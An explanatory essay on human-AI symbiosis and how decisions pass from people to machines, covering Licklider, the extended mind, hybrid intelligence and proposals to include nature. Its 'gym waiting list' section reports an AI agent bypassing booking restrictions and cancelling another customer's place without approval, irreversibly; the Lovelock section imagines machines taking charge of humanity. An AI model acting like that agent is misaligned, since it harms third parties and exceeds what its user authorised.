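# Human-AI symbiosis and the handing of decisions from people to machines

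## What symbiosis means and how a decision passes to a machine

Human-AI symbiosis means close, lasting collaboration between people and AI systems. The word "symbiosis" comes from biology, and writers apply it to arrangements as different as a driver following a navigation app and an office worker whose software books travel and answers email. In each case, a person hands part of a decision to a machine. Supporters expect people to benefit. Critics think the word hides a transfer of power to the machines or to the companies and governments that run them.

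In biology, symbiosis is a close and lasting association between organisms of different species. The German botanist Heinrich Anton de Bary defined it in 1879 as the living together of unlike organisms, a definition that does not specify which organisms benefit. Biologists distinguish three main kinds. In mutualism both species benefit, as when certain fungi take sugars from a plant's roots and supply the plant with minerals. In commensalism one species benefits and the other is unaffected, as when barnacles ride on a whale and feed from the water it swims through. In parasitism one species benefits and the other is harmed, as when head lice live on people. Some pairings shift between these kinds as conditions change.

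Many people use "symbiosis" to mean only mutualism, in which both sides benefit. Computing adopted that sense, largely through a 1960 paper by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In biology, the term also covers close relationships that harm one side. A person can likewise work closely with software for years and be worse off for it. The label "symbiosis" is therefore little guide to whether the person benefits, which depends on what they have handed over and on what terms.

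### The steps of a decision

Even a small decision has several steps. Somebody sets a goal, gathers options, ranks them, chooses one, acts on it and later reviews how it went. Software can take over some of these steps and leave the rest to people.

For a trip across town, an ordinary navigation app is a recommender because it finds possible routes, lists the fastest first and leaves the choice to the driver. A chatbot that takes into account that the driver hates motorways and has to collect a child on the way is an adviser, because it proposes one route and gives reasons. A driverless taxi is an agent, because the passenger names a destination and the car does nearly everything else.

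| Step | Recommender (route list) | Adviser (chatbot) | Agent (driverless taxi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Driver | Driver, sometimes with the chatbot's help | Passenger |
| Gathering options | App | Chatbot | Taxi |
| Ranking | App | Chatbot | Taxi |
| Choosing | Driver | Driver, often with one option in view | Taxi |
| Acting | Driver | Driver | Taxi |
| Reviewing | Driver | Driver | Passenger, mostly after the trip |

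Real products don't fit neatly into these columns. If an app starts reading out directions for the top route unless the driver taps another, the driver keeps little more than a veto. Still, the last column marks a real change, because agents let people hand over the task itself. The Indian Express observed in an August 2026 explainer that consumers have used AI for years to get recommendations, translations and fast routes, but that in most of these uses the decision to act stayed with them.

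### When asking becomes delegating

Software can perform the same steps for two people and take over more of the decision from one than from the other. For example, one driver glances at the suggested route and rejects it because she knows about the roadworks, while another follows it into the traffic jam.

In *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who study complex systems at the University of Zaragoza, define when a person delegates to AI. It happens when the person adopts a machine's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. Any one of these three lapses in scrutiny is enough, so a person who thinks hard about a chatbot's answer but compares it with nothing else can still be delegating. Adopting only the machine's framing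 can also count, as when a person ignores a chatbot's advice on a job offer but accepts its framing of the choice as a question about salary.

Under this definition, asking for information is not necessarily delegation. Someone who asks a chatbot which symptoms go with appendicitis is only looking something up. But if the chatbot replies that the pain is probably indigestion, and the person stays home because of that answer, they have delegated the decision.

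It is unclear how often people hand decisions to AI in this way. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies of people who consult AI about health, law, money and emotional trouble, but caution that these studies do not establish widespread delegation in the strong sense. Most measured intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and few observed what people did with the advice when the outcome was important. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest testing, for example, whether people follow an AI recommendation that conflicts with their own earlier view or an expert's, and whether they search less and seek fewer second opinions after repeated use. Until researchers run such tests at scale, the claim that people are handing their judgment to chatbots is a plausible hypothesis with little evidence.

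The definition also fits advisers better than agents. A person can inspect an adviser's recommendation before adopting it, but with an agent there may be nothing to inspect, and the person accepts in advance whatever the agent picks.

### The gym waiting list

A case from Australia shows the risk of accepting a machine's decisions in advance. On 10 August 2026 ABC News, the country's public broadcaster, reported on a man it called Andrew, who used OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate other software on its user's behalf. He reportedly ran it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

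Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes how Andrew, who found booking his morning workouts a chore, passed the job to an AI agent. The agent got around the gym's booking restrictions and secured classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up the waiting list. The booking software did not check whether a user had the right to cancel somebody else's place, so when the agent tried to cancel the place of the person at the head of the list, the cancellation went through. "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it wrote. Andrew asked it to put the other person back, and it replied that it could not.

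By this account, Andrew never told the agent to change the waiting list. He asked whether it could, and the agent tested the method on a real customer. In The Indian Express's version, the task he set was to move up the list. He did not approve the removal of another customer in either version. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, noted the next day that the agent had achieved the task in a way that the user did not explicitly approve and that the agent could not reverse. ASD calls this specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended.

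The story calls for caution, partly because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, as sceptics quickly pointed out. ASD's notice cites the ABC report for the facts, so it does not independently confirm them. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that nobody had specified the precise model and that the latest models from leading laboratories usually refuse such actions.

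But the problem remains even if some details are wrong. Andrew supplied a goal. The agent gathered the options, including one he had not imagined, then chose one and acted on it. Andrew could still review the decision, but too late to help the customer who had lost a place. A person who hands over a goal also hands over the choice of means, except for any they ruled out beforehand, and it is hard to rule out means they have not thought of.

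An agent is useful because it is free to choose its means, so this is not only a malfunction. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025), a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, give the example of a driverless taxi. They note that it could never serve the public if riders had to specify every action on the way, and that it must avoid accidents in a split second, without time to consult anyone. So people give the system an end goal and some constraints, and the system works out the rest. Giving the system more independence creates risk because people have less control or oversight.

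A designer can return one step to a person by making the agent stop and ask. ASD recommends having a person review, approve and monitor what agents do, and giving agents only low-risk tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of agents on the market, contrasts OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which seeks approval for sensitive operations, with the agent in the Comet browser, which proceeds on its own once a user has started it. Approval helps only if the designers have marked the right actions as sensitive, and they might not have included "cancel a booking".

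### What people hand over in practice

Most tasks people give to agents are much duller than the gym affair. The best evidence comes from Comet, which the American AI company Perplexity launched in July 2025. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of anonymized queries that Comet users made between 9 July and 22 October of that year. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as email or a calendar. An ordinary web search did not count because it only fetches information.

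Personal use accounted for 55% of agentic queries, professional use for 30% and education for 16% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The most common topic was productivity (36%), followed by learning and research (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%, followed by summarizing research and editing documents, at about 7% each.

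Six of the ten most frequent tasks are searching for or summarizing things. Buying a product is not among the ten, although the agent could do that too. Much of what these people gave the agent was therefore the gathering and sorting that comes before a choice, though whoever gathers the options can still shape the outcome.

These users were early adopters, and those with access from launch day were about 4% of users but made 19% of agentic queries. The sample leaves out business accounts. Five of the six authors worked at Perplexity, which has a product to sell. Yang and colleagues also warn against using the data to judge whether agents replace people's work or assist it, because a user may split a job into pieces, delegate one and do the rest outside the browser. The Indian Express noted that the records do not show why people felt comfortable handing over these tasks or which ones they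 would have refused to delegate. The records also do not show how carefully anyone checked the results, so we cannot tell how much of this was AI delegation in Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's sense.

Evidence from elsewhere does not fill the gap. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that developers build for agents, reports that research on agents that take actions is limited and skewed toward US-based platforms. In June 2026, a team drawn from the researchers behind the Comet study released a comparison of Perplexity's newer agent, Computer, with its search assistant. According to AiNews' *Perplexity Study Shows AI Agents Expanding Knowledge Work*, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session on matched tasks, compared with 33 seconds for the search assistant, and its users moved from doing each step themselves to defining goals and checking output. If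 that holds up, people are keeping the start and end of the decision and handing over the steps in between. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* rightly points out that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that its results are the kind a vendor would want to publicize.

People may start delegating decisions to machines without noticing or ever explicitly choosing to. Stefano Puntoni, a professor of marketing at the Wharton School, told The Indian Express that adoption may often be slow, with consumers handing over more and more tasks as companies build automation into products they already use.

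### Agency and autonomy, authority and influence

Arguments about handing decisions to machines easily go wrong when people confuse agency with autonomy. Agency is the capacity to set and pursue goals, and autonomy is doing so from one's own values. Someone who works hard to enter a profession their parents picked has plenty of agency but perhaps not much autonomy.

Engineers mean something less demanding when they call a machine autonomous. Chai and Railton treat agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, such as representing the surroundings, planning and learning from feedback. Autonomy is the capacity to exercise the others more or less without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has a modest amount of agency, and saying so doesn't require assuming that it has values. Chai and Railton add that people still specify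 most of the goals of present AI systems, while the systems have freedom over sub-goals and plans.

A machine can therefore gain autonomy in the engineer's sense without the person losing any in the other sense. A passenger who has chosen her destination gives up little autonomy when a self-driving taxi picks the lane. Her autonomy comes into question if somebody uses the taxi's screen to influence where she wants to go.

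Formal authority, the recognized right to decide, also differs from influence, which is a real effect on the outcome. The driver with the route list has all the authority over her trip, but she picks from the three routes on the screen, and the ranking has already excluded the rest. Decision-making power, the ability to settle an outcome, includes this power to fix which options anyone considers, which political scientists call agenda control.

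The same gap can open in a hospital or a government office with a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can stop, what a machine proposes. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that under pressure or at high volume this person can become a rubber stamp, while the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. They judge the person's role by whether he or she has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output. Andrew had full authority over his agent and contested what it had done, but by then there was nothing left to decide.

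### Five positions

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about whether to welcome the handover. Advocates of partnership hold that people and machines together can decide better than either could alone, as long as people keep setting the goals. Others would widen the partnership to include natural intelligence, meaning the problem-solving abilities of animals, plants and ecosystems. Still others argue that people should let machines make the decisions that machines make better. Those who warn of gradual disempowerment, however, expect AI to replace people in many small steps, each sensible by itself, that leave humanity with little influence over its economy, culture and government. Some critics think it is a mistake to look at the machines at all, because the power that users give up goes to the companies and governments that run them.

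## The case for a partnership of people and machines

The hope that people and machines can decide better together is older than the personal computer. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) described such a partnership at a time when getting an answer from a computer could mean spending a day with a programmer and then waiting a week.

### Licklider's fig tree

Licklider began with a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larva feeds inside the tree. He then quoted a dictionary definition of symbiosis that, like de Bary's, leaves open who benefits, and added the word "cooperative" before it, which made the relationship a friendly one. But the fig tree is an odd model for people who want to stay independent, because neither the tree nor the wasp can leave the partnership.

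Licklider contrasted the partnership with existing machinery. In older systems, the operator supplied all the direction and the machine only extended an arm or an eye. In some large computer-centred systems, designers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left people to do the rest. He counted neither as symbiosis and wrote that no man-computer symbiosis yet existed.

Licklider's evidence that people needed such a partnership came from a record of his own activities, kept in the spring and summer of 1957 during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. To compare six experimental results on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the figures, because no two experimenters had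 measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also admitted that he chose which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

Licklider timed only himself, and he acknowledged that the sample was inadequate and hoped that he was not typical. But his complaint is easy to recognize, and it led him to propose a division of labour. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, define the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that nobody had programmed for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It could also make elementary evaluations of possible courses of action, but in diagnosis and pattern recognition it would have a "clearly secondary status".

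Beyond this division, Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them, and he quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the real question is "What is the question?" He also observed that people give computers step-by-step instructions but give one another goals, and he looked forward to computers that could work out their own procedures for reaching a goal. People now give AI agents goals, much as he described.

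Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but said the fifteen might be ten or 500. He thought those years should be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

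This concession is a problem for anyone who wants a permanent partnership. If people set the goals because they are better at it, that reason weakens as machines improve.

### From Engelbart to the extended mind

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned a similar hope into a research programme in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He treated a person's ability to solve problems as the product of a system made up of the person and the language, artifacts and methods they have trained to use. To show how much a single artifact matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and compared his handwriting with ordinary writing and typing. People whose only pencils were that clumsy would write less and would probably think differently. Engelbart wanted to improve tools, working methods and training together, because a faster computer would do little for someone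 who still worked in the old way.

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) went further and claimed that some tools are part of the minds that use them. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, where players must judge whether a falling shape will fit into a gap. Turning the shape 90 degrees mentally takes about a second. Turning it on the screen takes about three-tenths of a second, including the time to select the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape fits. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would readily call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to withhold the word because the turning happens on a screen.

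Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because it plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

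They identify four features that make the notebook count:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when its information would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They thought the fourth was open to argument but the first three were crucial. By these standards, they expected the internet to fail for most users, though certain files on a person's own computer might pass.

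Critics such as Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert have long disputed that a tool becomes part of someone's thinking by helping with it. The case for partnership doesn't depend on settling this dispute. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) points out that even if a tool is only scaffolding, an outside support for thought, disrupting it would still need a justification. Clark and Chalmers had suggested that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

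### Whether a chatbot can be part of a mind

In 2025 Clark applied the idea to generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other material. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on people who repeatedly ask AI for information and come away with an illusion of knowing, Clark argues that such systems can in principle become part of an extended mind. But he says their users need "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep their own thinking from degrading when they hand some of it to a machine.

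This advice is hard to reconcile with the notebook, because Otto does not fact-check his notes, but a sensible person does check a chatbot. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a well-used chatbot fails the condition of automatic endorsement, so its user is only consulting it. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answers as readily as Otto accepts his notes meets the condition, but if she relies on them for consequential decisions, she is also delegating in Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's sense. Accepting answers without checking them would help make the chatbot part of her mind, but it also makes the chatbot dangerous to rely on.

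Otto also wrote his notes himself, whereas a chatbot composes answers that its user has never seen. An assistant that stores a person's own notes and preferences would be more like the notebook. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark predicts that people will soon routinely extend their minds with more personalized AI. He says the stored information has to be properly integrated with what the brain knows.

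*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) claims that AI working in the background of daily life is already moving in this direction. Its three criteria are that the person and the system adapt to each other, that the system does the same job as the mental process, and that each causally affects the other. The paper reports that the preconditions are visible in scheduling, communication, preferences and knowledge. But a calendar that learns its owner's habits could show some of these signs without being part of anyone's mind. The paper acknowledges that its theory would fail if long-term studies did not find the predicted convergence between people and systems.

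It may also matter who starts the exchange. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a machine could have an extended mind. They built Digital Andy, a language model connected to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications, and compared the store with Otto's notebook. They decided that Digital Andy did not qualify as an extended system, partly because a separate app fetched the passages for the model, whereas Otto chooses when to open his notebook. Their verdict concerns machines, but a similar difference arises for people. They decide to look something up when they open a chatbot to settle a point, but not when an email program offers a finished reply before they have thought about the message.

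### What is left when the tool is gone

A tool can help people think and still be bad for their other abilities. In *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (Nautilus, 2016), David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, distinguishes complementary artifacts from competitive ones. Practice with a complementary artifact leaves a skill behind. Expert users of the abacus, for example, come to work with a mental model of it and no longer need the beads. A competitive artifact, such as a mechanical calculator, improves performance only while the user has it. Without it, he writes, "we are no better than when we started".

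Krakauer also fears that competitive artifacts erode abilities people already had, which would leave them worse off than when they started. This is a stronger claim, and his short essay contains no measurements to support it.

A paper map is complementary for someone who studies it, because she gradually learns the town and can leave the map at home. A navigation app that calls out each turn is one of Krakauer's competitive artifacts. A driver might follow it to the same office for a year and still get lost when the phone's battery dies. But much depends on how people use maps and apps. A tourist can follow a map from junction to junction and remember nothing. A driver can also study the app's whole route, put the phone away and try to find the way.

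A chatbot can be either kind of artifact within the same hour. A student is practising mathematics if she asks it to point out the flaw in her proof and then repairs the proof herself, but not if she asks it for a complete proof and copies that out. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue on philosophical grounds that generative AI is likely to replace some of students' own mental activity and could make them passive learners. Help with course exercises was the most common single task in the Comet study, but the published categories do not separate requests for feedback from requests for complete answers.

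*Doom Researching* describes how AI can gradually replace a researcher's own thinking. A researcher who uses AI to find a reference or convert a unit still makes the intellectual judgments. If she has it summarize literature she would otherwise have read, she gives up part of the work of understanding it. If she then lets it decide which questions matter and what to conclude, she does little of the thinking herself.

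But people don't need to keep every skill. Otto's notebook is competitive by Krakauer's standard because it does nothing to improve his memory, but taking it away would be cruel. Few people regret that they can't work out square roots by hand. Krakauer's distinction is most useful when people need a skill to check the machine or to manage without it. A doctor who can no longer read a scan cannot tell when the software has misread one, whereas a driver whose app fails may lose an hour.

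### Hybrid intelligence

Hybrid intelligence is a research programme that tries to build such partnerships deliberately. *GPT is all you need* describes it as joint problem-solving that uses the different strengths of people and AI. The machine contributes speed and memory, and people contribute intuition, ethical reasoning and awareness of context. This is close to Licklider's division of labour. Researchers hope the pair will do better than either alone, but they have to measure whether it does in each case.

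Other traditions study people and machines as joint systems. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review of the terms these fields use, explains that cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) treats the machine as an extension of the body, while researchers in distributed cognition look for agency in whole networks of people and equipment. Researchers in hybrid intelligence treat agency as something they can adjust for each task. A hospital using this approach might let software sort routine scans and advise a doctor on doubtful ones, but leave conversations with families entirely to staff.

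*Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society* (Peeters, van Diggelen et al., 2020) distinguishes this outlook from two more familiar ones. People with a technology-centred view expect AI to surpass human abilities in every field. Some of them fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and others welcome it, but both groups tend to think that human involvement will eventually make decisions slower or worse. People with a human-centred view regard AI as a tool that by its nature will never have certain human qualities, such as empathy or moral reasoning. They want to use it only after carefully weighing its benefits and drawbacks, and they worry that its designers will overlook people's social nature.

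The collective view, by contrast, locates intelligence in groups of people and machines that work together over long periods. AI researchers have tended to call an achievement a breakthrough only when the machine managed it unaided. Researchers who study collective intelligence do not consider it cheating for people to help a program while it runs. They worry instead about harms that nobody notices by looking at one user at a time. For instance, a navigation app might fill a quiet residential street with traffic by giving every driver a good route.

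The case for partnership needs only the claim that groups can solve some problems that none of their members could solve alone. The collective view, as Peeters and colleagues define it, goes further and holds that true intelligence exists only in groups. This seems too strong, since a mathematician working alone is surely intelligent, even if she learned her mathematics from others. Peeters and colleagues themselves combine elements of all three views in their framework for designing AI systems.

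### Choosing which partnerships to build

The strongest argument for partnership starts from the fact that people have always thought with tools. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* notes that writing, diagrams, notebooks and calculators have long played a part in how people remember, compare and decide. Clark and Chalmers add language, and compare the human mind to a fish that swims efficiently by using swirls in the water, including some it makes with its own tail. Children grow up surrounded by words and their brains develop to use them, so there is no unaided adult mind to preserve.

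According to New Scientist, concern about this dependence on outside aids to thinking goes back at least to Socrates, and generative AI has greatly intensified it. In Plato's telling, Socrates passed on a warning that writing would make people forgetful. The warning may have been partly right, but anyone who gave up writing now to regain a better memory would lose more than they gained.

If this is correct, people need to decide which machines to think with, for which tasks and on what terms, rather than whether to think with machines at all. An advocate of partnership can be strict about those terms and refuse some partnerships altogether. She can prefer an app that shows several routes to one that shows only the route it ranks first, want schools to use chatbots that make students do the work, and insist that doctors keep practising the skills they need to catch a machine's mistakes.

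Dependence on a tool is not enough reason to reject it, since people came to depend on writing and slide rules, and both turned out well. A critic of an agent that answers email has to say what is wrong with that particular kind of dependence. But the history of earlier tools is no evidence that such an agent will be good for us.

### When the tool supplies the options

Critics reply that earlier tools did not choose people's goals or options. Otto wanted to see the exhibition before he opened his notebook, and the notebook only supplied the address. If he asks a chatbot how to spend Saturday, it may suggest the museum, along with two alternatives and a reason to prefer one of them, and so help to decide what he wants to do.

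Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* to describe work that falls between what a person intends, and so directs from within, and what extends into outside things. On their account, generative AI can enter the process while the person is still forming an intention. Someone who starts a sentence and accepts the machine's ending may find it hard to say whether she meant it all along.

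*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* makes a related point with the term "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019. AI extenders are capable and, unlike notebooks and calculators, adapt to their users. They can therefore weaken the ability they extend, make their users dependent and be used to manipulate them. A notebook cannot learn which falsehoods its user is most likely to believe, though it can mislead him if it contains an error. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, for example, who walks to 51st Street because he once wrote down the wrong address.

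Advocates can reply that the contrast with earlier tools is exaggerated. When Licklider worked with pencil and graph paper, the drudgery of plotting influenced which problems he attempted. A map that leaves out footpaths makes walkers less likely to consider them. People have also long relied on others to suggest options and goals. Clark and Chalmers think a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator could hold some of a person's beliefs. They even suggest that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold some of that customer's desires.

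This reply shows that AI is not the first outside influence on what people want, but not that its influence is harmless. Walkers who share a map can all discover that it omits a footpath, whereas a chatbot can give each user a different set of options, and possibly none of them will learn what it left out. The same chatbot may also advise a person about dinner, a job and a divorce, while a waiter knows only one menu.

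A better reply is that designers and users can decide how much of the choosing a machine does. Before asking for advice, a person can write down what matters to her. She can ask for several options, including some that the system ranked low, and require the system to wait for her approval before acting. These habits keep the goals and the final judgment with her, as Licklider proposed. They also take time, which is usually what she hoped to save. And setting the goal is not enough protection. Andrew's gym agent served his goal by a means he had not approved.

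Advocates also need a better reason than Licklider's for leaving goals to people. A machine might one day predict more accurately than a person can which career would suit her, but she would have to do the job, so she has a claim to make the choice. To use that claim, she needs enough practice at setting her own goals to notice when a suggestion doesn't fit them.

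## The case for including nature in the partnership

Licklider's partnership is between people and computers, and his paper mentions the fig tree and the wasp only to illustrate symbiosis. Some writers would include other living things, such as the tree and the wasp, as partners too. They think that judging a machine only by how well it serves people leaves out most of the living things its decisions affect.

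### Bridle's many intelligences

In *Ways of Being*, the British artist and technologist James Bridle (2022) asks readers to widen their definition of intelligence to include animals, plants and natural systems. The book's many examples include a slime mould, which has no brain but grows into a network much like the Tokyo subway, and a cress plant that fills its leaves with defensive chemicals in response to the sound of approaching caterpillars.

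In proto.life's interview *James Bridle on Their Book “Ways of Being”*, Bridle observes that AI has turned out less human than people expected and calls it a wholly different way of doing intelligence. If there is more than one way, they reason, there may be infinitely many, and people will find them in plants, fungi and ecosystems once they start to look. Bridle also says that intelligence arises when a being relates to the world around it, rather than sitting inside a body or a brain. They therefore value AI as a tool for making people recognize nature's intelligence and their own dependence on nature.

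Bridle also wants engineers to build machines differently, and asks in KQED's *Plant Intelligence, AI and Non-Human Personhood* what it would mean to make them "more like octopuses, more like fungi, or more like forests". According to Kirkus Reviews' *Ways of Being*, Bridle argues for the personhood of AI and sees distributed computer networks, which spread work over many machines, as a model for a more equal politics.

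The step from AI to nature is the weakest part of the argument. A chess program that works differently from a grandmaster shows that there are at least two ways to play chess, but it is not evidence about plants such as cress. That evidence comes from biologists and would be just as good without AI. AI may still help practically, for example by finding patterns in animal recordings that are too long for people to review.

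### Machines as relatives

*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) starts from Indigenous ideas of kinship. It responds to a manifesto in which the technologist Joi Ito approved of guidelines for designing AI around human well-being. The four writers think this still puts people at the centre. They propose a "circle of relationships" that includes animals, plants, rocks and, increasingly, machines, and they want people to treat machines as relatives rather than as tools or slaves. They stress that there is no single Indigenous view and that they don't speak for their communities.

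Three of the four draw on particular traditions. Noelani Arista uses the Hawaiian idea of *pono*, a state of balance that people can judge only by the health of the land and its inhabitants together. An AI that merely adds to its developers' wealth upsets that balance. Suzanne Kite describes a Lakota ceremony for making someone a relative, in which the person gives presents and a feast, because relatives owe each other things. Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, thinks an AI could have a place in the Cree circle of kinship.

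Pechawis's friends mostly disagreed. Early in 2018 he and his wife gave a dinner for mostly Native guests from several nations, and he was surprised by how fiercely some of them opposed the idea. One guest later wrote that AI had already advanced as an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a keeper of the Cree language whom Pechawis consulted, said he would accept an AI as a relative "with a proviso", and pointed out that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He expected many Cree people to refuse outright. Lewis and colleagues deserve credit for reporting so much resistance to their own proposal.

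### Lovelock's cyborgs

James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia hypothesis, expected machines to need the living world for their own sake. The hypothesis holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. His book *Novacene* (2019) predicted that existing AI would give rise to electronic beings that think 10,000 times faster than people. He called them cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh. He argued that they would have to keep the planet cool, and since organic life helps to cool it, they would have a reason to preserve plants, animals and people.

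But people would not be in charge. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, Lovelock compares our future position with that of a much-loved pet and suggests that the cyborgs may exhibit live humans much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. He says they will need organic life "initially at least". Euronews (2019) describes how machines, which have no use for oxygen, might later replace green plants with silicon ones that generate electricity, and Lovelock writes that "organic Gaia will probably die".

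By Lovelock's own account, the mutualism is temporary. Even its first stage is less secure than he suggests, because a machine that needs a cool planet may not need forests. He himself imagined cyborgs covering large areas of the Earth with mirrors to reflect the sun's heat.

### Who would lead

All three works deny that people are the natural masters of everything else, but they disagree about who should take the lead. Lovelock gives the lead to the machines. Lewis and colleagues give it to nobody, though the machine is the newcomer in their essay, where Pechawis imagines an AI learning an Indigenous language and waiting to be invited to a ceremony. Bridle wants people to stop assuming they are superior, but still has them design the machines and choose what to listen to. Bridle also calls AI a tool, a view that Lewis and colleagues think people should abandon.

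Suppose a government must decide whether to dam a river. A follower of Bridle might use AI to find out what the fish and the wetlands need, then leave the decision to people who had learned to care about those needs. Lewis and colleagues would presumably begin with the communities that already have obligations to the river, and ask on what terms a machine should join the discussion. In Lovelock's future, the cyborgs would decide before people had begun to discuss the matter.

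### A forest that would own itself

The artists Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire (2016), in *terra0*, designed a forest that would manage and eventually own itself. Their plan relied on a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically on a blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers. It had four steps:

1. The founders buy a plot and sign it over to the forest, which the contract represents. In return they receive tokens, so the forest starts out in debt to them.
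2. Every six months, software examines satellite images and estimates the number, age and condition of the trees.
3. The contract calculates how much wood it can sell without shrinking the tree population, and sells licences to log that amount.
4. The contract uses the income to buy back the tokens. Once the founders hold none, the forest has no other owner and can buy more land.

Software would gather the information, choose the amount and make the sale. But the founders set the goal, the trees supply only wood and data, and in the simplest version the contract follows rules that never change.

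The group tested the idea on a tenth of a hectare east of Berlin, with roughly 100 conifers. Weird Economies' *The Development of terra0*, the group's own account, explains why the test failed. Satellite images cost more than the wood could earn, and nobody wanted to buy so little wood. The legal status of smart contracts was unclear, and the group had only borrowed the land.

In 2018 the group connected a bonsai to sensors, cameras and a smart contract, and visitors to a website donated small amounts of the cryptocurrency Ether. When the system registered that the tree needed water, light or trimming, it paid the host gallery, which had agreed to provide care only on request. Four institutions hosted the bonsai in turn. Weird Economies presents this as a sign that non-human systems could become autonomous peers, but a thermostat connected to a payment system would do much the same. Carnegie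 Museum of Art describes a later proposal for a black gum tree in Pittsburgh to own its land through a non-profit organization.

The latest version began in November 2025. LAS Art Foundation's *Autonomous Forest* (2025) describes two forest plots near Beelitz, outside Berlin, and the German non-profit association that administers them. *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* (Peaster, 2025) explains that people buy digital tokens and lock them up in exchange for votes. The association must carry out the voters' decisions if they are lawful and fit its mission. It now hopes to take the forest out of the market altogether, instead of having it gain independence through trade. In *Building a DAO Within German Law*, a talk about the project, Seidler (2026) even proposed exploring how the model might work without a blockchain.

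Ten years on, the forest that was meant to run itself has a board, a 50-euro annual membership fee and a council of human voters. This may be a better way to look after trees, but the software now helps people vote and no longer decides how much wood to cut.

### Bank accounts for gorillas

Jonathan Ledgard, a former foreign correspondent for The Economist, proposed giving wild animals money. In *Digital Wallets for Endangered Wild Animals*, Ledgard and Meijaard (2021) complained that endangered animals had economic value only as processed body parts. They suggested giving each animal a digital identity and a wallet so that it could pay for its own protection, and named the great apes as good early candidates.

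Ledgard's company, Tehanu, tried this in Rwanda's Volcanoes National Park. According to Brookings' *Interspecies money is here*, a family of mountain gorillas received a digital identity and wallet in August 2024. *Gorillas with Digital Wallets* (2025), by Adastra, a company that worked on the project, reports that there were 19 gorillas, with three more born during the study. Software recognized the gorillas by their faces, AI inferred what they needed, and people living nearby were paid by phone for providing it.

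Accounts differ on how much the AI decided. In the Brookings article, AI helped to identify the gorillas' interests, and Tehanu made the payments as their trustee. ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts* reports that the AI spent the money. Finextra's *Tehanu completes world's first interspecies money transfer* reports that people used the model to assess the gorillas' needs and were paid once they had acted. The AI was an adviser in the Brookings and Finextra accounts but a decision-maker in the ExplorersWeb account, which makes a large difference to who would be responsible for a bad purchase.

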